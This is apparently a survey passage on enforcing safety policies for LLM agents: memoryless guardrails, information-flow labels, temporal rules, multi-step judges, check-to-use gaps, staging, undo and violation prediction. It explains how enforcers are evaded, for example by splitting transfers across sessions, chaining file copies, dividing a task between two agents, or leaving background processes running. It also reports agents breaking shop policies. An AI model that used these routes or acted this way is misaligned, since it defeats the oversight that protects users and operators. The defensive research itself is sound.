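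Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested whether guardrails that judge single actions well also keep whole tasks safe. They first gave guardrails 324 proposed actions on a desktop computer, each with the user's instruction and the current screen. The guardrails had to classify each action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, classifying 79.9% of the actions correctly.

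They then created 45 complete tasks by changing the files or settings around an ordinary request. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also contains other history that should remain. Deleting everything satisfies the request but destroys data that the user wanted to keep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the tasks, first alone and then with Gemini checking its actions:

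| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. Both models date from 2025. A difference of two runs out of 45 is too small to show even a modest benefit.

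The 79.9% on the first test did not predict this result well because that test contained many easier cases. Gemini correctly judged every action from ordinary task runs, but only half of the 58 actions from modified tasks. The best of the four guardrails reached 57% on those 58 actions. They make up 18% of the first test, while the second test consists entirely of modified tasks.

Steps that commit an operation are hard to judge because they look like progress on the task. Suppose an agent is asked to delete the YouTube entries from a browser's history, and it selects some entries and then presses Delete. Pressing Delete is correct if the agent has selected only YouTube entries and unsafe if it has selected everything, and some of the selected entries may be out of view further down the page. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave the guardrail the instruction, the current state and the proposed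 action, but no record of earlier steps. They also let a "candidate action" be either a single click or a short sequence, with one label for the whole. A guardrail that received the selection and the deletion together would have more of the evidence it needs, but it would have to hold back the selection until the agent proposed the deletion.

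## Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

An enforcer can judge every action in a run correctly by the rules for single actions and still allow a result that its owner wanted to prevent. For example, whether an agent should press Delete depends on what it selected beforehand. Whether it should make a payment, query a database or upload a file also depends on its earlier actions.

Suppose a gate has no memory and allows every action in a set G. The runs that it lets through are exactly those in which every action belongs to G:

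$$x \text{ passes} \iff a_i \in G \;\text{ for every action } a_i \text{ in } x$$

If a run passes a gate of this kind, so does any run that repeats or reorders its actions. The gate therefore cannot enforce a rule that permits an action once but not twice, or two actions in only one order. It can only prevent the forbidden runs by banning one of the actions completely.

There are three main reasons why permitted actions can combine into a forbidden result:

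| Cause | Permitted | Forbidden | What the enforcer must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | One payment of £3,100 | Two payments of £3,100 for one invoice | The total so far |
| Order | A manager approves, then the agent pays | The agent pays, then a manager approves | Whether the approval has happened |
| Data flow | Upload a report | Copy a confidential file over the report, then upload it | Where each file's contents came from |

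Data flow also involves order, since it is harmless to upload the report before the copy is made. But enforcing a rule about order requires only a record that a certain call happened, while enforcing a rule about data flow requires tracking which file went into which, possibly through a long chain of copies.

### The same upload, allowed and then denied

*Tether* infers what shell commands do from their system calls, and its main example concerns data flow. A company keeps its inventory in `servers.csv` and does not want the file sent to GitHub. Its agent may use the file locally and upload harmless status reports to GitHub. The agent uploads `report.txt`, copies the inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again, which sends the inventory to GitHub.

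Tether gives each file r a label σ(r), which here is either Public or Sensitive. The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restricted than", so Public ⊑ Sensitive, and ⊔ picks the more restricted of two labels. The policy allows an upload of a file only if

$$\sigma(\text{file}) \sqsubseteq \text{Public}$$

When the agent copies a file s to a destination d, Tether replaces the destination's label:

$$\sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \text{loc}(d)$$

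Here loc(d) is a label for the directory that contains d, which is Public in this example.

| Step | Inferred action | Label of the report at the check | Verdict | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory to the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive ⊔ Public = Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

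Without the label, a gate would have to block step 1 or step 2 to prevent the leak. Blocking step 1 would also stop the status reports, and blocking step 2 would also stop the agent from making a local copy that never leaves the machine.

The agent could try to hide the transfer by copying the inventory to `tmp.csv` first and then to the report. Each copy keeps the inventory's label, so the same rule blocks the upload no matter how many intermediate copies the agent makes. If the agent later overwrites the report with a public template, the report's label returns to Public and the upload is allowed again, because the report no longer contains the inventory.

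In all these copies, the data moves between files without reaching the model. If the agent instead prints the inventory, the contents enter its prompt, and Tether has to assume that they may influence anything the model writes. It therefore keeps a label T for the agent's context:

$$\text{read } r:\; T' = T \sqcup \sigma(r) \qquad\quad \text{write } r:\; \sigma'(r) = \sigma(r) \sqcup T$$

A fuller version of the upload rule requires both the file and the context to be Public. Under this rule, an agent that has printed the inventory cannot send GitHub even an old report it has not touched. T can only rise during a run, because Tether has no operation for lowering it. Such an operation, called *declassification*, would be easy to add, but someone would have to decide when it is safe. Without it, an agent that needs to upload reports should copy sensitive files without printing them.

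### Checking order while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order in which an agent acts. One example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service tasks, where a shop's policy required the agent to identify customers before doing anything else. A customer named Sofia Li gave an order number and asked to return a camera. Although a guardrail used a language model to check the agent's behaviour, the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without identifying her.

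Agent-C's rule permits `get_order_details` only if an earlier call identified the user, that user owns the order, and the order exists. Without the ownership condition, a customer could identify herself and then read a stranger's order.

While the model writes a tool call, Agent-C

1. parses the text so far into a proposed call,
2. looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order,
3. uses an SMT solver to test whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule,
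4. if it would, goes back and samples different text, with a penalty against the same violation, and
5. repeats this until the call complies or it runs out of retries.

In Sofia Li's case, this leads the agent to identify her first. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to a single function name or argument. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so Agent-C has to resample the whole call for them. Changing one argument also risks another result like the £620 payment for a £6,200 invoice.

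| Model | Complied with the policy, alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task and complied, alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C is designed to guarantee full compliance with the formal rules, so the 100% compliance rate is mainly evidence that it works as intended. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, since an enforcer that blocked everything would also achieve full compliance. Both models date from 2025. The open-weight models in the tests complied only 38% of the time without a guardrail and 82% with AgentSpec.

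Some of the rules depend on facts that no earlier call contains. In another test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its prompt forbade it. Agent-C compared the account with the shop's record of the original payment and blocked the call. A rule could use the same kind of lookup to limit a running total, if the shop's records contain one.

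### Dogwood's conditions on past calls

Cedar gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request, so it treats a tenth identical transfer the same as the first. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past actions and their results. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood checks these conditions against a log of events and adds the outcome to the request, which Cedar then evaluates as before.

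AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has examples that address all three causes:

| Rule | Cause it addresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a transfer if it brings the total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more | Accumulation | Two transfers of 1,000 go through, and a third does not |
| Permit a transfer only if no other has completed since the latest approval | Order | Each approval covers one transfer |
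| Permit a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned | Data flow | The agent cannot pay an account number that it made up |

The approval rule uses an operator called `since`, so the first completed transfer uses up the approval. A simpler operator, `formerly`, tests only whether an event happened within some period. With `formerly within 1h`, an approval at 10:00 would permit any number of transfers until 11:00.

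The rule about accounts connects one earlier result to one later argument, but longer chains are harder to cover. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from uploading any file into which it has copied the inventory. The agent can copy the inventory to `tmp.csv`, copy that file to the report, and upload the report. A second rule could cover chains of two copies and a third could cover chains of three, but the agent can always add another copy. *Tether* keeps labels on files for this reason, since monitors that store only past events have to reconstruct each flow over a fixed number of steps.

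A Dogwood policy could instead forbid all uploads after any use of the inventory. This blocks every chain, but it also blocks reports unrelated to the inventory, much as the no-send automaton blocks harmless messages.

AWS's *Temporal policies* limits the period a condition can cover to 24 hours, so a monthly spending limit needs a total from somewhere else. An agent could also copy a file on Monday and upload it on Wednesday, when the copying is too old for any condition to match.

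Conditions on past events also make policies harder to check when people write or change them. According to InfoQ, Cedar's automated analysis does not support such conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. When someone edits a Dogwood rule about past events, no tool can prove that the new version allows no more than the old one. In a Cedar policy, the analysis would catch that kind of mistake, as it did with the discounts on limited-edition products. Evaluating a rule can also take longer as the event log grows, and the log can contain sensitive data.

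Policies that use memory can sometimes still be analysed. Ray proved that software can analyse rules with rising totals if each total is compared with a fixed number. *Tether* lets a policy writer prove that no sequence of actions, however long, can lead to a specified bad state, such as one in which secret data has entered the agent's context. The loss of analysis is therefore a limitation of Dogwood's current conditions and tools, which other designs can avoid.

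### Labels on the values that tools exchange

Tether labels files. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems published in 2025, instead label the values that pass between tool calls.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models. One receives the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, without reading any emails or web pages. The other extracts facts from that untrusted material but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Suppose the program takes an address from an email and sends a confidential document to that address. Reading the document and sending an email are both permitted, but the interpreter can block this call because the recipient is not one of the document's permitted readers.

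FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop and tracks labels for both secrecy and trust. A single untrusted web page in the model's context would make the whole context untrusted, just as printing the inventory makes Tether's context Sensitive. To avoid this, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the context keeps its label.

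These systems need information about what each tool does with its arguments. If a shell command copies one file over another, labels on the command's text will not record the copy. Tether covers that case by labeling files.

Labels do not help with accumulation, because combining a label with itself changes nothing:

$$\text{Public} \sqcup \text{Public} = \text{Public} \qquad \text{but} \qquad 3{,}100 + 3{,}100 = 6{,}200$$

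However many public reports an agent uploads, they stay Public. A spending limit needs a number that grows.

Labels can express some forbidden combinations of facts if a designer uses sets as labels and takes ⊔ to mean their union. A list of employees could have the label {names}, and a table of salaries the label {pay}. A file that combines them gets the label {names, pay}, and a rule can forbid sharing any file whose label contains both. But the designer has to think of the dangerous combination in advance.

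| System | Accumulation | Order | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | If the tool's own records contain the total | Yes | Only connections that a rule spells out |
| Dogwood | Within one session and 24 hours | Within one session and 24 hours | Chains of a fixed length |
| CaMeL and FIDES | No | Only where a label records the earlier step | Yes, for values passed between calls |
| Tether | No | Only where a label records the earlier step | Yes, including copies between files |

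No system in the table fully covers all three causes, so an agent that handles both money and confidential files may need a counter as well as labels.

### What judges miss across several steps

A judge can read an agent's history and look for dangerous combinations of actions that no rule covers. Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, tested this with agents that carry out scientific research. They collected 80 runs in which an existing system that checks each tool call separately had approved every call, but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. These runs averaged 3.5 calls each.

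SciTrace's own checker is a language model, Qwen2.5-72B in this test, which reads all the earlier calls before it judges the next one. It flagged at least one call in 63 of the 80 runs (78.8%). In one of these runs, an agent designing a clinical trial for transplant patients searched the literature, modelled high doses of a drug, and wrote a protocol that raised the dose quickly with only monthly monitoring. Each call was within the tools' normal limits, but together they produced a dangerous trial design. SciTrace changed the protocol to include weekly monitoring and a lower maximum dose.

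The 63 include calls that SciTrace modified as well as those it blocked. Its score for a call is

$$s = 0.4\,H + 0.4\,C + r$$

where H is 1 if the overall request is harmful, C is 1 if the call completes a dangerous sequence, and r is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how unsafe the call is by itself. SciTrace blocks a call if s is above 0.5 and modifies it if s is between 0.4 and 0.5. If the request seems harmless and the latest call is safe by itself, a dangerous sequence scores exactly 0.4. The system therefore tries to redirect the agent in the cases that a single-call check is most likely to miss.

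The checker did worst in information science, where it flagged 9 of 14 runs. In one run it missed, an agent auditing an institution's systems retrieved the employee directory, matched the names to publications, and then requested salary bands for the same people. Together the results formed a sensitive profile of each employee. The checker had access to the whole history and still gave the final call a score of zero. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that they designed it mainly to recognise dangerous sequences in chemistry and biology.

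Language models made both sets of judgements in this test, so the 78.8% measures how often one model agreed with another. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. None of the 80 runs was safe, so the test does not measure how often the checker would interrupt harmless research.

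In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors of a different judge. The StepGuard model has 4 billion parameters and can check each proposed call in light of earlier ones or review a finished run. Its training examples include pairs of runs that share the same history up to one step, where the agent does something unsafe in one run and avoids it in the other.

The researchers sorted all 575 of its errors by hand and gave each a single main cause. Of these, 268 were unsafe cases that StepGuard had passed:

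| Main cause of the miss | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malicious intent | 53 | 19.8% |
| Misunderstood what a tool does, or missed its malicious use | 47 | 17.5% |
| Missed a violation of authorisation or privacy | 47 | 17.5% |
| Missed a risk that developed over several steps | 47 | 17.5% |
| Missed an injected instruction that depended on context | 44 | 16.4% |
| Harmful or false content, and other causes | 30 | 11.2% |

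The 17.5% is a share of StepGuard's misses, not of all multi-step risks, so it cannot be compared with SciTrace's detection rate. It also understates how often the sequence matters, since a violation of authorisation may also depend on an earlier step. The errors come from tests on both single steps and finished runs, so some occurred when StepGuard had access to the complete run.

In live tests, StepGuard reduced successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2% on AgentDojo, but only from 21.2% to 9.3% on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so length may not be the main reason.

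### Is more memory enough?

One could object that composition is not really a separate problem. Let $h_i$ be the whole history up to and including action i. If the gate treats this history as the thing to check, then for any safety property P,

$$x \in P \iff h_i \text{ is a good prefix for every } i$$

Each check now covers one object, as it did for the gate without memory. All the forbidden examples in this section fit the formula. No later action can repair a payment that exceeds the total, a lookup without identification or an upload of the inventory. By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce any rule against such violations if its state machine can recognise the good prefixes.

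This is correct and useful in practice. If an agent can split a payment to avoid a limit, the solution is usually to have the existing enforcer keep a record of earlier payments rather than to invent a new kind of enforcer.

But the history in the formula has to include every relevant event, and a gate has only the events that reach it. Suppose an agent stores the inventory in a database and retrieves it with a later command. Tether cannot trace data inside the database, so it must either block the database or lose track of the label. Dogwood has similar gaps in larger systems. AWS warns that its conditions do not control requests between a gateway and agents in different accounts or regions.

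A caller can also split the history between sessions, because Dogwood keeps a separate history for each session and the caller chooses the session's identifier. Under the rule that denies a transfer once the total reaches 3,000, a caller can make two transfers of 1,000 in each session. With three sessions, the caller can move 6,000 within five minutes without breaking the rule in any of them. AWS says that such limits should not serve as a security control against a determined caller.

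Two agents can divide a task in the same way. One reads the inventory and posts a summary in a shared chat, and the other uploads the summary. Neither agent both reads the inventory and uploads something, so both obey a rule against uploading after reading. To prevent this, the label would have to stay attached to the chat message, and both agents' enforcers would have to respect it. For a spending limit, the enforcers would have to share one total.

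A shared and complete history is still not enough for a policy that compares different runs. *Non-interference* requires that secret inputs have no influence on public outputs. For any two runs x and y that the system could produce,

$$\text{in}_{\text{public}}(x) = \text{in}_{\text{public}}(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{out}_{\text{public}}(x) = \text{out}_{\text{public}}(y)$$

Suppose a confidential file records whether a company will close its Leeds office. An agent reads the file and then posts "Maintenance tonight" on a public page. Here are two ways that the agent might behave:

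| Agent | Post if the office will close | Post if it will stay open | Does the post reveal the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maintenance tonight | Maintenance tonight | No |
| B | Maintenance tonight | No maintenance tonight | Yes |

If the office will close, both agents produce the same trace. Even a gate with perfect memory would have the same evidence in both cases, although agent A satisfies non-interference and agent B does not. Non-interference is therefore one of the policies that Schneider showed a monitor cannot enforce exactly.

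A stricter rule like the no-send rule would stop B, but it would also stop A. Labels are a more selective version of the same approach, but they can still miss influence that doesn't transfer the secret text. Suppose the agent has read the file, so its context is Sensitive, and there are two public files, `yes.txt` and `no.txt`. It copies one of them to `answer.txt`, depending on the plan. Tether's rule for copies gives `answer.txt` the label of the file it came from, which is Public.

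The agent cannot upload `answer.txt` because its context is Sensitive. But a later run that starts with a clean context can, and anyone who knows what the two files stand for will learn the plan. A policy could prevent this by blocking all copying to public files while the context is Sensitive, but the agent could not then make even an ordinary backup of a public file after reading anything confidential.

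## Actions whose effects come late or overlap

An enforcer with a complete record of an agent's calls must still decide how to treat calls that have not finished. If the agent has ordered one payment and the bank has not yet replied, whether a second payment fits within the limit may depend on whether the first goes through.

### Four moments in one action

An agent proposes an action, an enforcer checks it, software sends the request, and the effect occurs. Classical theory treats these four moments as one step of the trace. When a monitor allows `send`, the message has gone before the next symbol arrives. With an agent, the four moments can be seconds or weeks apart, and each gap can break a different assumption:

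| Gap | What can happen in it | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to check | A web page changes, so the same click now presses a different button | Each symbol has a fixed meaning |
| Check to request | The balance that justified a payment falls | Actions are atomic |
| Request to effect | The agent proposes more payments before this one settles | Actions happen one at a time, in order |
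| After the call returns | A script that the call started uploads a file | Every relevant action passes through the enforcer |

### Three transfers at once

InfoQ recounts an example from AWS's announcement of Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on past calls. A policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 before any of them completes. Dogwood records a *request* event for a call and a *response* event when the tool returns successfully, and a rule can add up either kind.

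| Transfer | Earlier responses | Verdict | Requests, including this one | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The rule that sums responses lets the agent move $6,000. Even if the rule also adds the current transfer, each check computes a total of only $2,000. That version would have worked if the agent had sent the transfers one after another.

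Checking the calls in order does not solve the problem. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a session can have only one authorization request in progress at a time. The transfers overlap anyway, because each is still running when the next check begins.

As with the pending invoice payments, counting requests can block a permitted transfer if an earlier one fails. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a denied or failed call still counts against a limit on attempts until it drops out of the time window. Under this rule, the policy would deny a mistaken request for $20,000, and that request would then block even a $10 transfer for the rest of the window.

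AWS advises that caps should usually count attempts, while prerequisites such as approvals should depend on outcomes. But a rule about outcomes can also fail when calls overlap. Under the rule that each approval covers one transfer, only a completed transfer uses up the approval. If the agent sends a second transfer while the first is still running, the approval is still unused, so the rule permits both. Changing "response" to "request" in the rule does not help, because AWS counts the current request when it checks the rule, so every transfer would block itself.

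### Payments that might still happen

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, offer an alternative to counting only requests or only responses. Before a worker agent sends a payment, their protocol reserves the maximum amount it could cost. The reservation stays in place until the receiving service confirms the payment or proves that it did not happen. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six categories:

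$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}$$

Quarantined money is set aside for requests that the worker has sent but whose outcomes are uncertain. If nobody can ever establish a request's outcome, the protocol forfeits the money for that request.

Suppose the agent with the $5,000 cap has sent two transfers of $2,000. One completed, and the other timed out without a reply. The agent now proposes a third.

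| What the enforcer counts | Verdict on the third transfer | If the lost transfer failed | If it completes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed transfers | Allow | Correct | $6,000 moves, a violation |
| Requests | Deny | Blocks a permitted transfer | Correct |
| Reservations | Deny for now | Allows the third once the bank proves the failure | Correct |

A timeout shows only that no reply arrived, so the protocol never returns money to the budget after a timeout alone. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a model checker and by deliberately crashing two processes, and their tests caught a faulty version that refunded money on a timeout. The tests did not involve real payment services, which may not supply the proof the protocol needs. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that an unknown outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to resolve it, such as a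 status page or a request the caller can safely repeat.

Zhu and Wang also prove that if two agents lose contact with each other, they cannot both remain free to spend the same last $2,000. Each can keep working only if it received its own share beforehand, so one agent may run out while the other still has money.

### The gap between check and use

Another process can replace a file after an enforcer has checked its name, which is why Rex refers to open files by number. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that operate a web browser. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent observes it, $s_u$ its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The problem occurs when

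$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can appear over the spot that an agent has already decided to click. In another case, an agent decides to buy something because the price is below the user's limit, but the price then rises while the "confirm" button stays in place. An attacker who controls the website can time such changes without touching the model or its prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found that the weakness was widespread.

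Their defence records changes to the page while the model is choosing an action, and checks that record just before the action runs. If something relevant has changed, it cancels the action and tells the user. This shrinks the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to around a tenth of a second. Some gap remains because browsers cannot check a page and act on it in a single step. The record also covers only the page, so the defence would miss a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the screen.

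A slow enforcer can make this problem worse. MobileGrail's median check takes 4.7 seconds, which is long enough for an app to replace the screen being checked.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP*), studied the same problem in tool calls. In 56 of 66 tasks from AgentDojo, they found that one call reads something and a later call assumes it has not changed. One of their defences is a finite automaton that halts risky pairs of calls. GPT-4o labelled which pairs were risky from the tools' descriptions, without seeing the user's request. The automaton detected only 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent itself planned.

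Another defence fuses two tools into one, so the model no longer has to read the first result before making the second call. This cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. A third defence rewrites the user's prompt. Together, the three defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

Fusing tools changes the unit of action because the agent proposes one operation instead of two. But another program can still alter the data in the 0.07 seconds between the check and the change. The gap disappears only if the system that holds the data does both together. A bank could do this by accepting "transfer £400 only if £500 will remain" as one instruction.

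Without such an instruction, a rule can at least limit how old the information is. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may trade only if a price lookup has completed within the past 30 seconds. The price can still change in that time. The published rule also does not require the lookup to be for the same security, so looking up one stock's price would permit a trade in another.

Researchers have barely studied this gap in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on it, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues.

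### Effects that outlast the call

A shell command can return immediately and leave a program running. If an agent runs `python sync.py &`, the `&` puts the script in the background, where it could upload files an hour later. Tether pauses any process that is still running when its command exits, then resumes or ends it according to the policy. But Tether's tracing also stops when the main command exits, so Tether cannot observe what a resumed process does.

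As a fallback, *Tether* can ban background processes, scheduled jobs, connections to database servers and access to database files. Among runs that need no judgement about content, this ban could stop 36.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena without Tether tracing them in detail. The second figure is probably higher because LinuxArena imitates production software, which normally relies on databases and background services.

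One proposal is to trace the whole container in which the agent runs, rather than one command at a time. The enforcer would then have to keep making decisions after the tool call ends.

Scheduled jobs create a long gap between when a script is checked and when it runs. Suppose an agent schedules `backup.sh` to run every night, and an enforcer reads the script and approves the schedule. If the agent edits the script the next day, the job will no longer run the version the enforcer approved. Checking the script each time the job starts would solve this, but the enforcer would have to run at night, when no user is available to answer questions.

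Stored text can also have a delayed effect. Suppose an agent reads on a forged web page on Monday that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves this in its memory. On Thursday, the agent uses the note to pay an invoice. Saving the note had no outside effect, and the payment may be within every limit. A label marking the note as untrusted would let an enforcer connect the two events, if the software saves the label with the note and loads both in later sessions.

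Deleting the note would protect future payments but would not reverse Thursday's. To find that payment, someone would need a log of which actions relied on the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a bad record or its consequences.

### Holding effects until approval

An enforcer can respond to late effects by holding them back (*staging*), undoing them afterwards or predicting them. Suppose an agent is about to email a confidential file to the wrong person:

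| Response | What it can do about the email | Effects it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Hold it until a check is complete | Those whose results the agent needs before it can continue, and those already released |
| Undo | Nothing useful once the recipient may have read it | Disclosures, and anything other people have done as a result |
| Prediction | Warn that the agent is likely to send it | Those missing from the model, and those that have already happened |

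*Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction T and holds back all of its outside effects E. The transaction can commit only if

$$\text{valid}(T, C_t) \;\wedge\; \text{staged}(E) \;\wedge\; \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Here W and D are the local state that Cordon can restore, and $C_t$ contains the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at the time of the commit. If the user withdraws permission while an email is waiting, the email is no longer valid and does not go out.

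*Atomix* (2026) shows why the order in which effects are released matters. Its example is a trip with a refundable hold on a flight, a hotel booking with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email. If the email goes out and the hotel booking then fails, the agent can cancel the flight hold but can't unsend the email. A runtime that separates running a tool from releasing its effects can delay the email until the bookings have succeeded.

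This works because neither booking depends on a reply to the email. If the agent had to ask a customer for a passport number, staging the question would stop the trip, just as holding back `count` stopped the warehouse program. Once an effect is released, Cordon can only record it or compensate for it.

### Undoing an effect

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) distinguish *restoration*, which returns things exactly to their earlier state, from *compensation*, which reaches an acceptable substitute at a known cost. Restoration requires that the system has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email fails the third requirement as soon as it arrives.

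They classified 536 tools from 20 servers:

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| No effect | 333 |
| Restorable | 31 |
| Compensable at a known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | 39 |
| Irreversible | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the irreversible class and 15% are restorable. These labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo, so the registry may understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo.

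Even a successful undo can do damage if someone else has worked on the same data in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, a database and Git, a system that records successive versions of a project:

- Restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edit in every case. A method that merged the two versions kept the edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file alone if both edits were on the same line.
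- Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.
- After a colleague had saved a newer version in Git, the usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

In the last case, the command always means "remove the latest version", but a different version had become the latest. Undo therefore has its own gap between check and use, and an enforcer should check an undo command like any other action.

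An undo command that cuts back the agent's own context can be dangerous too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always return an agent's context to an earlier point, while the world is only partly reversible. If the software cuts the context back to a point before a payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again.

Better ways to undo actions in outside services would require changes to those services. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that after a mistaken payment, an agent's software has little more than a request identifier and a compensating action. It proposes that services accept an identifier for the whole task, pass it to any other services they call, and reverse everything done under it on request. Such a service could cancel a hotel booking and the taxi the hotel had ordered, but it could not undo what a recipient had learned from an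 email.

### Does a refund cancel the violation?

Suppose the invoice agent pays £6,200 and gets a full refund an hour later. It has still broken the rule "never pay more than £5,000", because the payment remains in the trace.

The company could choose a different rule, such as "by the end of each day, payments minus refunds must not exceed £5,000". Under this rule, the refund does repair the problem. But a gate cannot allow the £6,200 payment and rely on a refund, because it can neither make the supplier return the money nor delay the end of the day. It has to enforce the stricter rule that the net total never exceeds £5,000. An enforcer could safely allow the payment only if it could issue the refund itself, which would make the refund what Khoury and Hallé call an insertable action.

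The choice between these rules depends on whether the company objects to the payment itself or only to losing the money. If the payment breaches a sanctions law, a refund does not undo the breach. If the concern is the bank balance, a prompt refund may be enough, as long as the balance did not matter during the hour before the refund.

Some consequences also remain after a refund. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this *phantom compensation*. For example, an agent may cancel an order after the supplier has turned away another customer to fill it. The agent's trace contains an order and a matching cancellation, so a rule that compares the two detects no violation. For confidential data, the two kinds of rule give the same result, because no later action can undo the disclosure once the recipient has read the file.

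### Predicting the violation

If an effect cannot be undone and its cause is hard to block, an enforcer can try to intervene earlier. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then goes to collect a parcel. A rule forbids it to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The last event before the violation is a clock tick, which no monitor can prevent, so the enforcer has to act while the robot still has time to return.

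ProbGuard learns how likely the robot is to do so:

1. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one abstract state.
2. Software records runs of the agent and counts the transitions between states. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", so the model gives this transition a probability of 16.85%.
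3. From these probabilities, it calculates the chance $P_{\text{safe}}$ that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Suppose that at each step, a robot that has left the stove on returns with probability 0.6, runs out of time with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays away. Ignoring later trips,

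$$P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene.

In tests with a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, stricter thresholds prevented more violations but also stopped more useful work:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
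| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings gave a much better balance than stopping the agent at the same threshold, because it could turn off the stove and continue. But a warning is only text in a prompt, and the agent can ignore it.

ProbGuard also monitored a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios that ended in a violation, and it gave some warning in all of them. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive. A monitor that flags every drive will always warn early, so the 38.66-second result is weak evidence that ProbGuard can predict violations.

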